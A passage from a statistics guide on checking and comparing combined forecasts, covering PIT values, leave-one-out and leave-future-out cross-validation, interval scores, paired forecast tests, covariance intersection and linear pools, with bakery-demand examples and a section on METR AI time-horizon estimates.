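If forecasts are calibrated at every level, PIT values are uniform: a tenth of them fall between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A histogram of the values shows what kind of error the forecasts have. Intervals that are too narrow give a U shape, with too many values near 0 and 1, intervals that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and biased forecasts give a slope. In the five-forecast example, the lowest and highest tenths of the range would each hold about 23% of the values instead of 10%.

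The forecaster needs LOO here too. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, explain that a case left in the fit pulls its forecast towards its own outcome, which moves its PIT value towards 0.5 and makes narrow intervals look better than they are. With LOO, the forecaster calculates each PIT value from a distribution fitted to the other cases. Nguyen, Bonici and colleagues (2024), who brought the method to astronomy in *LOO-PIT*, use importance sampling to avoid refitting the model for each case. They fit it once, draw many plausible parameter values from that fit, and reweight the draws to resemble draws from a fit without the case.

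Folding the PIT value u into v = |2u − 1| gives a direct measure of coverage. The value of v is 0 for an outcome at the median of the forecast distribution and near 1 for one far out in either tail. A central interval contains the outcome exactly when v is no larger than the interval's nominal level. For the bakery, v is 0.866, so only central intervals above 86.6% contain the outcome. The share of cases with v below 0.8 is the coverage of 80% intervals, and coverage at any other level is found the same way.

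Valentin tests all levels together with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between actual and nominal coverage. The one-sided version rejects at the 5% significance level if the shortfall at any nominal level exceeds √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 12 points for 100 cases and 27 points for 20. The largest shortfall in the five-forecast example is 26 points, and it happens to be at about the 80% level. With 20 cases, the test would often miss it, and a single count at 80%, chosen in advance, is more likely to catch it. The PIT is more useful with longer records and for showing what went wrong.

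A bias of 0.3 standard deviations lowers a 95% interval's coverage by only about one point, so Valentin's description of the one-sided folded test as effectively blind to bias is fair for small biases. But a bias of a whole standard deviation lowers coverage to 83%, and the folded values show this as they would any other shortfall. Folding hides the direction of the bias, so the forecaster needs the unfolded histogram to see it.

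### Why leave-one-out results are not independent

Both the binomial and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov calculations assume independent cases. Leave-one-out results are not quite independent even when the cases are, because the forecasts for any two cases are fitted to almost the same data. With 20 cases, each fit uses 19, and any two fits share 18 of them.

Tesso and Vehtari proved in 2026 that this dependence is not negligible for records of finite length. In their approximation, the covariance between two LOO-PIT values that comes from the shared parameter estimates is

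(1/n) × fᵢᵀ I⁻¹ fⱼ

where fᵢ measures how sensitive the PIT value of case i is to the model's parameters, and I is the information that one case carries about those parameters. The covariance therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it is larger for models with more parameters. What matters is the ratio of the effective number of parameters to the number of cases. When the ratio is close to zero, the values are nearly independent.

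When the forecast is a fitted average, the LOO errors are dependent. The residuals around an average always add up to zero, so the LOO errors do too, and if some cases are above their forecasts, others must be below. The PIT values are then spread more evenly than independent values would be, so a test that assumes independence rejects good forecasts less often than it should. It is also less likely to reject bad ones.

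Tesso and Vehtari measured this in simulations with a correct model, where a test at the 5% level should reject 5% of the time. They simulated 50 groups with 5, 10 or 15 cases in each, ran each setting 5,000 times, and fitted a flexible curve plus an effect for each group. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected at most 0.2% of the time. The Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the tails, rejected 0% of the time with 5 cases per group, 3% with 10 and 5.6% with 15. One of their own tests, designed for dependent values, rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time in every setting. It calculates a p-value for each PIT value and combines these p-values in a way that tolerates correlation between them.

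Each correlation shrinks as the record grows, but the number of pairs grows much faster, so the total effect may not disappear. With 750 cases, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still rejected only 0.1% of the time.

Counts of hits behave similarly if the interval width is estimated from the same record. Suppose a forecaster estimates the standard deviation of normal errors from past cases and checks 80% intervals by leaving one case out. In long records, the standard deviation of the hit count is then only about 60% of the binomial value, because a run of large errors also widens the intervals. Twelve hits out of 20 would therefore be stronger evidence of a problem than the 3% binomial probability of so few hits suggests. The binomial figure is closer to right for a combination that assumes the forecasts' errors are independent, because its width doesn't depend on the combined forecast's past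 errors.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a simulated baseline because even a correct model doesn't always give uniform LOO-PIT values. The forecaster generates many artificial records for which the assumptions hold, runs the whole LOO procedure on each, and notes how the count or histogram varies. The forecaster then compares the real result with that spread instead of a textbook distribution.

### What to hold out when cases are related

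Leaving one case out tests how well the forecaster predicts a missing case from all the others. This matches the real task of predicting a new case only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could have been the new one.

Time series usually fail this condition. If the owner removes March and refits on the rest, April's sales help to predict March, even though April hasn't happened yet on the real forecasting date. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, conclude that LOO is too optimistic when the task is to predict the future from the past. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes LOO on a time series as measuring interpolation (filling gaps) instead of prediction.

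How much the LOO check overstates coverage depends on how strongly errors persist. Successive errors in the airline data of Bates and Granger had a correlation of 0.54. If each error carries over that fraction of the last one, a model that uses the errors on both sides of a gap has 1/(1 + 0.54²), or 77%, of the variance it would have using only past errors. Intervals that reach 95% coverage in the LOO check would then cover about 92% of future months. With a correlation of 0.9, they would cover 85%.

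Leave-future-out cross-validation tests forecasts in the order they would be made in practice. The forecaster picks a minimum record, say the first 24 months, fits everything to it and predicts a later month, then adds one month to the record and repeats. The test forecasts must look as far ahead as the real ones, say three months, and use only outcomes the forecaster would have known when making each forecast. This leaves the first 24 months untested. The early fits also use less data than the final one, so their coverage may be worse than future coverage.

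When cases come in clusters and the intervals are for a new cluster, the check should leave out a whole cluster at a time. Suppose the bakery chain has 10 branches with 12 Saturdays each, and the owner wants intervals for a new branch. Let the errors have a variance of 1 between branches, because neighbourhoods differ, and 1 from week to week within a branch. Under LOO, the forecast can use a branch's other 11 Saturdays to estimate how that branch differs from the rest, so the error variance is about 1.08. For a new branch it is at least 2. Intervals with 95% coverage in the LOO check would therefore cover at most 85% of Saturdays at the new branch.

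For an existing branch, though, removing it entirely would discard information that the owner will have. *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) makes the same distinction for drug studies. It advises leaving out whole patients to judge forecasts for new patients, and leaving out a known patient's later measurements to judge forecasts of how that patient's drug levels will develop.

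Clusters also reduce the number of independent tests. Ten branches give 120 hits or misses, but if a branch's intervals tend to hit or miss together, the evidence may be closer to ten independent cases than to 120. The binomial test would then reject good intervals too often. Shared fitting has the opposite effect. Resampling whole clusters gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. Koyun did this for the trial simulator, where up to three comparisons came from the same trial and could share a control group.

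### Failures that the check can miss

Even a correct hold-out tests the forecaster only on past conditions. If a competitor opens next month, leaving out past Saturdays won't show how coverage will change. Koyun's 90% intervals covered 90.6% of comparisons in held-out trials from the training period, but 87.4% in trials that reported later. When Koyun held out a whole medical area, such as cancer or infectious disease, coverage ranged from 77% to 95%, depending on the area and on how the interval widths were set.

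Roth found a similar problem with random splits, which mix old and new cases. In datasets with verified timestamps, random splits overstated the AUC by an average of 0.023 compared with splits by date. In datasets without real change over time, there was almost no difference. A forecaster can look for such a change by comparing the hit rates of early and late cases, but only if the change has already begun.

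Coverage can also be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of case, as with the 94% average that combined 99% coverage in calm periods with 89% in turbulent ones. Valentin suggests sorting cases into three to ten groups by their stated uncertainty and testing each group separately. Inverse-variance combinations can also naturally be sorted by how much the input forecasts disagree, because the formula ignores that disagreement when setting the interval's width. The forecaster should choose the groups before looking at the hits, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find one with poor coverage.

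Most of this is impossible with a small record. To tell 89% coverage from 95% in turbulent periods, a forecaster needs about 107 turbulent cases, or more than 200 in total if half are turbulent. With 20 cases split into four groups of five, a forecaster can detect only very poor coverage, because even at 80% coverage, a group of five has two or more misses about a quarter of the time.

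## How do you tell whether one combined forecast is better than another?

Coverage can show that a forecast's intervals are too narrow, but it can't rank forecasts. A baker who predicts between 0 and 1,000 trays every Saturday has perfect coverage, but the forecast isn't useful. Choosing the forecast whose coverage is closest to the nominal level doesn't work either, because the rival baker's range of 8 to 32 trays may be as well calibrated as the owner's 16.1 to 23.9. Ranking forecasts requires a score that accounts for both the width of the intervals and the outcomes they miss.

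### The interval score

For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if it falls outside)

A lower interval score is better. When an outcome falls outside the interval, the score increases by 10 times the distance to the nearer end for an 80% interval, 20 times for a 90% interval and 40 times for a 95% interval.

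Suppose the owner's 95% interval is 16.1 to 23.9 trays and demand turns out to be 24.4. The interval is 7.8 trays wide and the outcome is 0.5 outside it, so the score is 7.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 27.8. The rival's interval contains the outcome and scores 24, which is the better score that day. But the owner scores only 7.8 on Saturdays without a miss. If the owner's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 trays, the owner's average score is about 9.4, below the rival's minimum of 24.

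With a penalty rate of 2/α, forecasters do best by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end by a tiny amount δ adds δ to the width, and it reduces the penalty by (2/α)δ whenever the outcome is above the interval. On average, the two balance when the outcome is above the interval with probability α/2. The same is true at the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best average score by leaving out a probability of exactly α/2 on each side.

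A model whose intervals cover more outcomes can still have a worse interval score. Bai, Tsion and colleagues (2026), in *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock*, used six machine-learning models to predict the environmental score, from 1 to 100, on the energy certificates of homes in Westminster, London. On 15,512 held-out homes, CatBoost's 90% intervals covered 88.6% of outcomes. Random Forest's intervals covered more but had a worse interval score, 30.18 against CatBoost's 26.50.

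Random Forest's intervals were wider than CatBoost's, averaging 20.82 points against 17.45, which accounts for most of the gap between their scores. The rest of each score is the penalty for misses, 9.36 for Random Forest and 9.05 for CatBoost. Random Forest missed less often but had a slightly larger penalty, so its misses must have been further outside its intervals on average.

### Scoring a whole distribution

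Inverse-variance weighting gives a full probability distribution, and an interval uses only two points of it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all of it. Write F(x) for the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and y for the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Lower is better, and a forecast that puts all its probability on one number has a CRPS equal to its absolute error.

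You can also compute the same score by drawing random values from the forecast distribution, taking their average distance from the outcome, and subtracting half the average distance between two draws. If the bakery's forecast is normal with a mean of 20 trays and a standard deviation of 2, and demand is 23, the score is 3.12 − 1.13 = 1.99 trays. An overconfident forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 would score 2.44.

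The CRPS is also an average, over all levels, of penalties on the forecast's quantiles. The 90% quantile of demand, for example, is the value that demand has a 90% chance of staying below. In practice, researchers often use only a few levels. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses the nine levels from 10% to 90%. Such a score gives little information about 95% intervals, whose ends are at the 2.5% and 97.5% levels.

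The choice of score can change the ranking. In the five-forecast example, a forecaster could use one forecast with the correct width, the average of all five with the width from the inverse-variance formula, or the same average with the correct width. With normal errors, their long-run averages would be:

| Forecast | 80% interval: coverage | 80% interval: score | 95% interval: coverage | 95% interval: score | CRPS |
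|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, correct width | 80% | 4.96 | 95% | 6.61 | 0.80 |
| Average of five, formula's width | 54% | 4.55 | 74% | 8.13 | 0.65 |
| Average of five, correct width | 80% | 3.84 | 95% | 5.12 | 0.62 |

The average with the correct width is best on every score. The average with the formula's width scores better than the single forecast at the 80% level and on the CRPS, because its centre is more accurate, but worse at the 95% level, where misses are penalised more heavily. Its CRPS is only about 6% worse than with the correct width, so a forecaster who compares combinations by CRPS alone could easily accept an interval that misses a quarter of outcomes. Anyone who will act on 95% intervals should compare combinations by their scores at that level.

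### Comparing forecasts case by case

An average score comes from a limited number of cases, so one combination may score lower than another by luck. Suppose a forecaster tests two combinations, A and B, on eight held-out cases and records their absolute errors. The same steps work for interval scores or the CRPS.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
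| A's error | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 4.75 |
| B's error | 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 6.00 |
| B minus A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

A's errors range from 1 to 9 and B's from 2 to 11, so the two sets mostly overlap. Their variances are 7.93 and 11.43. If the forecaster treated the two sets as separate samples, the standard error of the difference in means would be √(7.93/8 + 11.43/8), or about 1.56. A mean difference of 1.25 would then be smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

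Both forecasts were scored on the same eight cases and had large errors on the same ones. Their errors have a correlation of 0.99, so subtracting one forecast's errors from the other's removes most of the variation. The paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.71, which gives a standard error of 0.71/√8 = 0.25. The mean difference is five standard errors from zero. A paired t-test compares that ratio with a t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for B's extra error is 0.66 to 1.84.

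The paired t-test assumes that the differences are independent of one another and that their mean is roughly normal. The errors can have any distribution. With only eight cases, the forecaster can't reliably check normality and may prefer the sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference. Case 5 is a tie, so it is dropped, and A was better in the other seven. If each forecast were equally likely to be better in each case, the probability that one of them would be better in all seven is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016.

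The sign test is less affected by outliers, but it tests which forecast scores better more often, not which has the better average score. This can be badly misleading for interval scores, because the narrower of two intervals scores better whenever both contain the outcome. In the five-forecast example, the formula's narrower 95% interval beats the correct one in at least 74% of cases, even though its average score is much worse (8.13 against 5.12). With enough cases, a sign test would show a statistically significant advantage for the wrong interval.

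Forecasters who compare methods over many series can't sensibly average the raw errors when the units differ, as with loaves and megawatts. Shchur and colleagues instead take the ratio of two models' errors on each task, then the geometric mean of those ratios, so that a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ cancel out. To get a confidence interval, they resample the 100 tasks 1,000 times, always keeping the two models' errors on a task together. They don't report intervals for each model's average, since those would ignore the correlation between models.

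### Forecasts made in sequence

The paired t-test fails when the differences depend on one another, as they often do in time series. If a company forecasts sales three months ahead every month, consecutive forecasts share two months of surprises, so their errors tend to be similar. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, allows for this. For n forecasts made h steps ahead, *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, gives it as

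DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)) / n]

where d̄ is the mean score difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. The original test compares DM with a normal distribution.

It rejects too often in small samples. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

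and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-step forecasts, the correction turns the test into the ordinary paired t-test. In the eight-case example, DM is 5.35, the factor is √(7/8) = 0.935, and the product is 5.0, as before. The correction matters more at long horizons. With five years of monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, it reduces the statistic by 19%.

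The corrected test still assumes that the differences keep the same mean and variance over time, and that there are enough of them to estimate the covariances. Eight differences are too few. If the eight cases were consecutive two-step forecasts, γ₀ would be 0.44 and γ₁ would be −0.29, so the estimated variance would be negative and the statistic would be undefined. Newey–West weights prevent a negative estimate by shrinking the covariances at longer lags. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) uses a version of these weights on about 200 economic forecasts.

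A test of whether two forecasts are equally good can reject too often, even with a Newey–West correction. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for these comparisons, reports simulations in which the two forecasts were equally good, so a 5% test should have rejected 5% of the time. One Newey–West version, which used covariances over many lags with normal critical values, rejected 11% to 12% of the time. Versions with wider critical values, which allow for error in the variance estimate, stayed close to 5%.

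### When almost nothing misses

All these tests are less reliable for interval scores at high nominal levels. Coelho (2026) points out in *Comparing tail forecasts* that when both intervals contain the outcome, their scores differ only by the difference in their widths, which is known before the outcome. Only misses provide new information, so the effective sample size is the number of misses.

Suppose the narrower of two 95% intervals actually covers only 90% of outcomes. There is a 12% chance that it misses none of 20 held-out cases. If so, it scores better on every case by about the same amount, so the standard error is tiny and a paired test strongly favours it.

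Coelho simulated pairs of 99% intervals that had equal average scores, with 250 outcomes for each comparison. A two-sided 5% Diebold–Mariano test should favour the narrower interval 2.5% of the time. It did so 12% of the time with normal errors and 19% with heavy-tailed ones. The 1997 correction barely helped, because the score differences are lopsided, with many small gains for the narrower interval and a few large losses. A bootstrap-t test, which finds its critical values by resampling the cases, accounted for most of that lopsidedness. It favoured the narrower interval at most 3.6% of the time in all but the smallest design, where the rate was 6.4%.

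The ordinary test favoured the narrower interval at more than double the nominal 2.5% rate in every design where that interval had fewer than 25 expected misses. Calibrated 80% intervals need 125 cases to reach 25 expected misses, and calibrated 95% intervals need 500. The problem was milder in real data. Coelho compared six interval methods on seven data sets, splitting each record in half and checking whether significant results in the first half pointed the same way as the averages in the second. They always did for 80% intervals, but only 90% of the time for 99% intervals.

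This bias favours the inverse-variance width, which is already too narrow, over a wider one. When the record is short, a score for 80% intervals is a safer basis for choosing between them than a score for 95% or 99% intervals.

### Why leave-one-out differences are not independent

With only 20 or 30 cases, the forecaster will probably use leave-one-out cross-validation. The score differences, like the hits and misses, are then not quite independent because, as *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* points out, each case is scored and also helps fit the forecasts for the others.

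Suppose 19 of the bakery's Saturdays had demand near 20 trays, and a street festival pushed the other to 40. The owner compares two forecasts for each Saturday, the mean and the median of the other Saturdays. When the festival is held out, both miss badly. When an ordinary Saturday is held out, the festival is among the remaining 19 and raises the mean to 21.05, while the median stays near 20. One unusual day has moved 19 of the 20 differences in the median's favour, but the paired standard error is calculated as if those differences were independent.

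*A Bayesian approach for fitting semi-Markov mixture models of cancer latency* (2024) defends the paired t-test on LOO differences for large samples, arguing that the influence of any one person becomes negligible. That is reasonable when the two forecasts really differ. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found that the standard error is unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that the models don't allow for, or when there are few cases. They also cite a 2004 proof by Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance is unbiased in general.

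More data doesn't always help when comparing similar forecasts. Sivula and colleagues compared a model with no explanatory variable to one with a single variable that had no real effect. The error of the leave-one-out comparison stayed strongly skewed however large the sample became. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) found a related failure with the Lasso, a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. Cross-validation intervals were accurate for the error of one Lasso fit, but intervals for the difference in error between two fits with slightly different amounts of shrinkage contained the true value far too rarely.

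The usual standard error is valid only if replacing one training case changes the differences much less than they vary from case to case. This condition can fail when two forecasts are nearly identical, because the differences then hardly vary. Bayle and colleagues proved that in their comparison the effect of replacing a training case, relative to that variation, grows at least as fast as the square root of the sample size.

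In forecast combination, two sets of weights often give almost the same forecast. A "significant" advantage of weights proportional to 1/variance over weights proportional to 1/standard deviation is therefore suspect, but for the same reason, choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

Roth found that cross-validation standard errors can be unreliable even for a single model. For each of about 1,800 datasets, Roth withheld half the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, and built a nominal 95% interval for the model's AUC from the spread between folds. Only about 55% of the intervals contained the AUC on the withheld half. Using the t multiple for five folds instead of 1.96 raised coverage to about 70%. Leaving out the usual division by √5, which makes the interval more than twice as wide, raised it to about 87%.

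Roth attributes the shortfall to the folds' shared training data, which can't explain all of it. The AUC on the withheld half is also an estimate, with about as much sampling error as the cross-validated one, so even an interval of exactly the right width would have contained it only about 83% of the time. The t intervals still fell at least 13 points short of that. These figures are for five folds and don't apply to LOO. LOO has as many folds as cases, so it hardly needs the t multiple, but its differences still share their training data.

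### Scores that come in families

An October 2026 re-analysis of AI "time horizons" applies paired differences to data with several layers of dependence. METR, a research non-profit, gives AI systems software tasks and estimates each system's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes on tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. The standard method assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the human time.

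Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line with a curve shared by all the AIs. They used results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, which METR had grouped into 79 families of related tasks. They divided the families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and calculated the paired difference in score between each new model and the straight-line model.

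The number of separate pieces of evidence is much smaller than the number of attempts. An AI that tries the same task several times usually succeeds every time or fails every time. This happened for 83% of the AI–task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent attempts under the straight-line model. Tasks within a family also tend to be similarly hard, so Nguyen and Fithian based their confidence intervals on the 79 families. With about three tasks per family, treating the tasks as independent could have made the standard error too small by a factor of up to 1.7.

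Both new models scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Every measure used the same attempts, so the 12 results are not independent. For most individual AIs, the interval for the difference included zero, so the evidence for the curve comes mainly from pooling them. The gains were largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. This fits the finding that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AIs, a pattern a straight line can't represent. For the strongest AIs, the curve and the line are nearly the same, and cross-validation intervals are least trustworthy when comparing such similar models.

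### The best of many

The tests described so far assume that the forecaster chose the two forecasts before seeing the scores. If someone tries ten ways of combining forecasts and then tests the winner against a simple average on the same scores, the winner's lead is probably partly luck, and these tests don't correct for that.

If ten combinations are exactly as good as the simple average, and their score differences are independent and normal, the best of them will appear better by 1.54 standard errors on average. With the standard error of 0.25 from the eight-case example, that is an advantage of 0.39 by chance alone. The chance that at least one combination looks significantly better than the simple average at the usual threshold of 1.96 is 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single combination. Combinations of the same inputs have correlated scores, so these effects are usually smaller, but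 the forecaster can't easily tell by how much.

Roth measured this kind of luck by training the same model with ten random seeds (numbers that set the random choices made in training) and reporting the best result. No seed is really better than another, but picking the best one raised the AUC by an average of 0.137 with 50 rows of data and only 0.005 with 10,000 rows. Forecasters with short records are closer to the 50-row case.

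In the housing study, choosing the closest of the six models for each home with hindsight would have given an average error of 2.14 points on the energy-cost score. Bai and colleagues tested a rule that chose a model for each home in advance, using the models' errors on similar homes. Its average error was 3.60, slightly worse than the 3.48 from using CatBoost for every home. The paired difference was small, at 0.126 points, but its confidence interval of 0.092 to 0.160 excluded zero.

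The simplest protection is to decide on one comparison in advance. A forecaster who wants to try many combinations can use nested cross-validation and choose the combination in the inner loop. A cruder option is to divide the significance threshold by the number of combinations tried, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.005 for ten combinations. In the eight-case example, the paired t-test would still pass with its p-value of 0.002. The sign test could never pass with only eight cases, because even eight wins out of eight give a p-value of 0.008.

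## Can a different way of combining give an honest width?

In the five-forecast example, the combined error has a variance of 1.2, but the inverse-variance formula gives 0.4. Other rules for merging the same forecasts give variances between 1.2 and 2.8. Because the five forecasts are equally good, all of these rules center the interval on the simple average and differ only in its width.

### Restoring the correlations

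The most direct repair is to include the missing covariances. Let S be the error covariance matrix, with the forecasts' error variances on the diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan show that the best weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse matrix, S⁻¹. The variance of the combination is one over the sum of all the entries of S⁻¹, as in Winkler's model. In the example, S has 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so S⁻¹ has 5/6 on the diagonal and −1/6 elsewhere. Each row of S⁻¹ adds up to 1/6, so the weights are equal, and the five rows add up to 5/6. The variance is therefore 6/5, or 1.2, which is correct.

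The best weights can be negative, which Steinhardt and Jagadeesan find somewhat odd. Suppose the bakery combines only its sales model (error variance 4) and the manager's forecast (error variance 9). If the covariance of their errors is 3, the manager gets a weight of 1/7. If it is 5, the manager gets −1/3 and the model 4/3. A model forecast of 20 trays and a manager's forecast of 23 then combine to 19, which is lower than both. This happens because, with a covariance of 5, the manager tends to exaggerate the model's mistakes, so a manager's forecast above the model's is a sign that the model's is already too high.

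The forecaster has to estimate the covariances from past errors, which made the weights unstable for Clemen and Winkler's GNP models. Five forecasts require estimates of 5 variances and 10 covariances. In the five-forecast example, with only ten past cases and normal errors, the variance calculated from the estimated covariance matrix would average 0.72, while the combination's true variance would average 2.16. That true variance is higher than the variance of any one forecast alone, and the 95% interval would cover only about 70% of outcomes. With 20 cases the two averages are 0.96 and 1.52, and coverage is still below 90%.

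A forecaster can avoid most of this estimation by assuming a simple structure for the errors. Suppose each of the five forecasters states a variance of 1 for irreducible noise and 1 for the forecaster's own error, and that these own errors are independent. The inverse-variance formula is then valid for the own errors and reduces their variance to 0.2. Adding the noise variance afterwards gives 1.2. Cohen, Mbuvha and colleagues (2020) use this order in *Healing Products of Gaussian Processes*, merging the experts' predictions of the underlying function first and adding the observation noise at the end.

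Few forecasters publish the two variances separately, though. The forecasters' own errors must also be independent, and those of Gaussian-process experts are not independent in regions without data.

### Precision weights that sum to one

If the correlations are unknown, the forecaster can choose a rule that is safe whatever they are. The inverse-variance formula adds up the forecasts' precisions. Cao and Fleet's method, the generalised product of experts, first multiplies each precision by a weight ωᵢ:

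1/P = ω₁/P₁ + … + ωₘ/Pₘ

Here Pᵢ is the stated variance of forecast i and P is the claimed variance of the combination. Setting every ωᵢ to 1 gives the inverse-variance formula. If the ωᵢ sum to 1, the combined precision is an average of the input precisions, so adding forecasts no longer shrinks the variance towards zero. In the five-forecast example, P is 2.

Engineers who merge estimates from several sensors or robots call the version with weights summing to 1 covariance intersection. They often can't tell how much two estimates depend on the same data. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would give a combined variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection keeps it at 1.

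The claimed variance is never too small if the inputs are honest, meaning that each forecast's mean squared error is no larger than its stated variance. The proof takes a few lines:

1. The combined forecast gives forecast i the weight ωᵢP/Pᵢ, and these weights sum to 1. Its error is therefore e = ω₁(Pe₁/P₁) + … + ωₘ(Peₘ/Pₘ), which is an average, with weights ωᵢ, of the quantities Peᵢ/Pᵢ.
2. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so e² ≤ ω₁P²e₁²/P₁² + … + ωₘP²eₘ²/Pₘ².
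3. Averaged over many cases, each eᵢ² is at most Pᵢ. The average of e² is therefore at most P²(ω₁/P₁ + … + ωₘ/Pₘ) = P²/P = P.

No step uses the correlations. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) proves the corresponding bound for estimates of several quantities at once, such as a robot's position in two directions. But the guarantee requires honest inputs, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states.

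The drawback of covariance intersection is a wide interval. In the example, the 95% intervals cover about 99% of outcomes and the 80% intervals about 90%. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all the data as totally correlated, so it can't use any independent information in the sources. For equally good forecasts, its interval is too wide by a factor of the square root of the effective number of forecasts.

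How much that matters depends on the application. Forty growth forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so the rule's interval would be only 10% too wide, whereas the inverse-variance formula makes it nearly six times too narrow. For the survey's inflation forecasts, the rule's interval would be about 30% too wide. Gaussian-process experts can have nearly independent errors where data are plentiful, and there Deisenroth and Ng found that the rule became more conservative as they added experts.

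Forecasts of unequal quality cause another difficulty. With ωᵢ = 1/3 for each of the bakery's three forecasts, the claimed variance is 7.7 when the true variance is 4.07, mainly because the supplier's poor forecast lowers the average precision. Choosing the ωᵢ that minimize P doesn't help, because for a single quantity this gives all the weight to the forecast with the lowest stated variance. The owner then gets back the sales model's forecast with its interval unchanged.

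The sum of the ωᵢ is, in effect, the assumed number of independent forecasts. In the five-forecast example, the sum is 5 under the inverse-variance formula and 1 under covariance intersection. The right sum is 5/3, the effective number of forecasts, which gives a variance of 2/(5/3) = 1.2. A forecaster who roughly knows the correlation can therefore choose a sum between 1 and 5.

Weights proportional to 1/standard deviation, which Steinhardt and Jagadeesan lean towards, still make the interval too narrow if the forecaster calculates the variance as though errors were independent. For the bakery, these weights give a claimed variance of 3 and a true variance of 4.83, so the 95% interval covers 88% of Saturdays. That is the same coverage as with inverse-variance weights, and the central forecast is less accurate. In the five-forecast example, the weights are already equal, so the change has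 no effect.

### Widening when forecasts disagree

Physicists who pool measurements of a constant often check whether the measurements differ by more than their stated errors would explain. They use the Birge ratio, named after the American physicist Raymond Birge. With x̄ for the combined value, its square is

R² = [(x₁ − x̄)²/σ₁² + … + (xₘ − x̄)²/σₘ²] / (m − 1)

They multiply the combined standard deviation by R if R is above 1, and usually leave it unchanged if R is below 1.

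This rule detects some failures that the inverse-variance formula misses. When the bakery's manager predicts 35 trays instead of 23, the Birge ratio is about 3, and the combined standard deviation rises from 1.6 trays to 4.7. The rule also works well for measurements with independent errors whose stated variances are all too small by the same factor. If every true variance is four times the stated one, R² is 4 on average, which is the factor by which the combined variance needs to increase.

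This widening fails when forecasts share their errors. In the five-forecast example, the shared noise cancels out of every difference between forecasts, so they vary around their average with a variance of 1. Their stated variance is 2, so R² averages 0.5 and the forecaster usually leaves the interval unchanged. R happens to exceed 1 in about 9% of cases, and widening in those cases raises the 95% interval's coverage from 74% to 75%.

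For equally good, honest forecasts whose errors have correlation r, R² averages 1 − r. The ratio therefore looks more reassuring as the correlation rises, even though the inverse-variance formula does worse. A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee good coverage either. If the five forecasters all stated a variance of 1 instead of 2, R² would average 1, as it should for honest forecasts with independent errors, but the 95% interval would cover only 58% of outcomes.

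### The linear pool

The variance of a linear pool is the average of the stated variances plus the disagreement, D. D is the weighted average of the squared distances between the individual forecasts and the combined one. In the example, D averages 0.8, so the pool's variance averages 2.8.

This is too large, and simple algebra shows by how much. Each forecast's error is the combined error e plus that forecast's distance from the combined forecast. If you square the errors and take their weighted average, the cross terms cancel because the distances average to zero, which leaves

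average squared error of the forecasts = e² + D

If the stated variances are correct, the left-hand side averages 2. The variance of the combined error is then 2 minus the average disagreement, or 1.2. The linear pool's variance is 2 plus the disagreement, so it overstates the variance by twice the disagreement.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, proved, without using the forecasts' variances, that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide whenever the forecasts differ. The pool's PIT value is the weighted average of the input forecasts' PIT values, each of which is uniform with a variance of 1/12. Their average has a smaller variance unless they are always identical, so the pool's PIT values bunch towards the middle.

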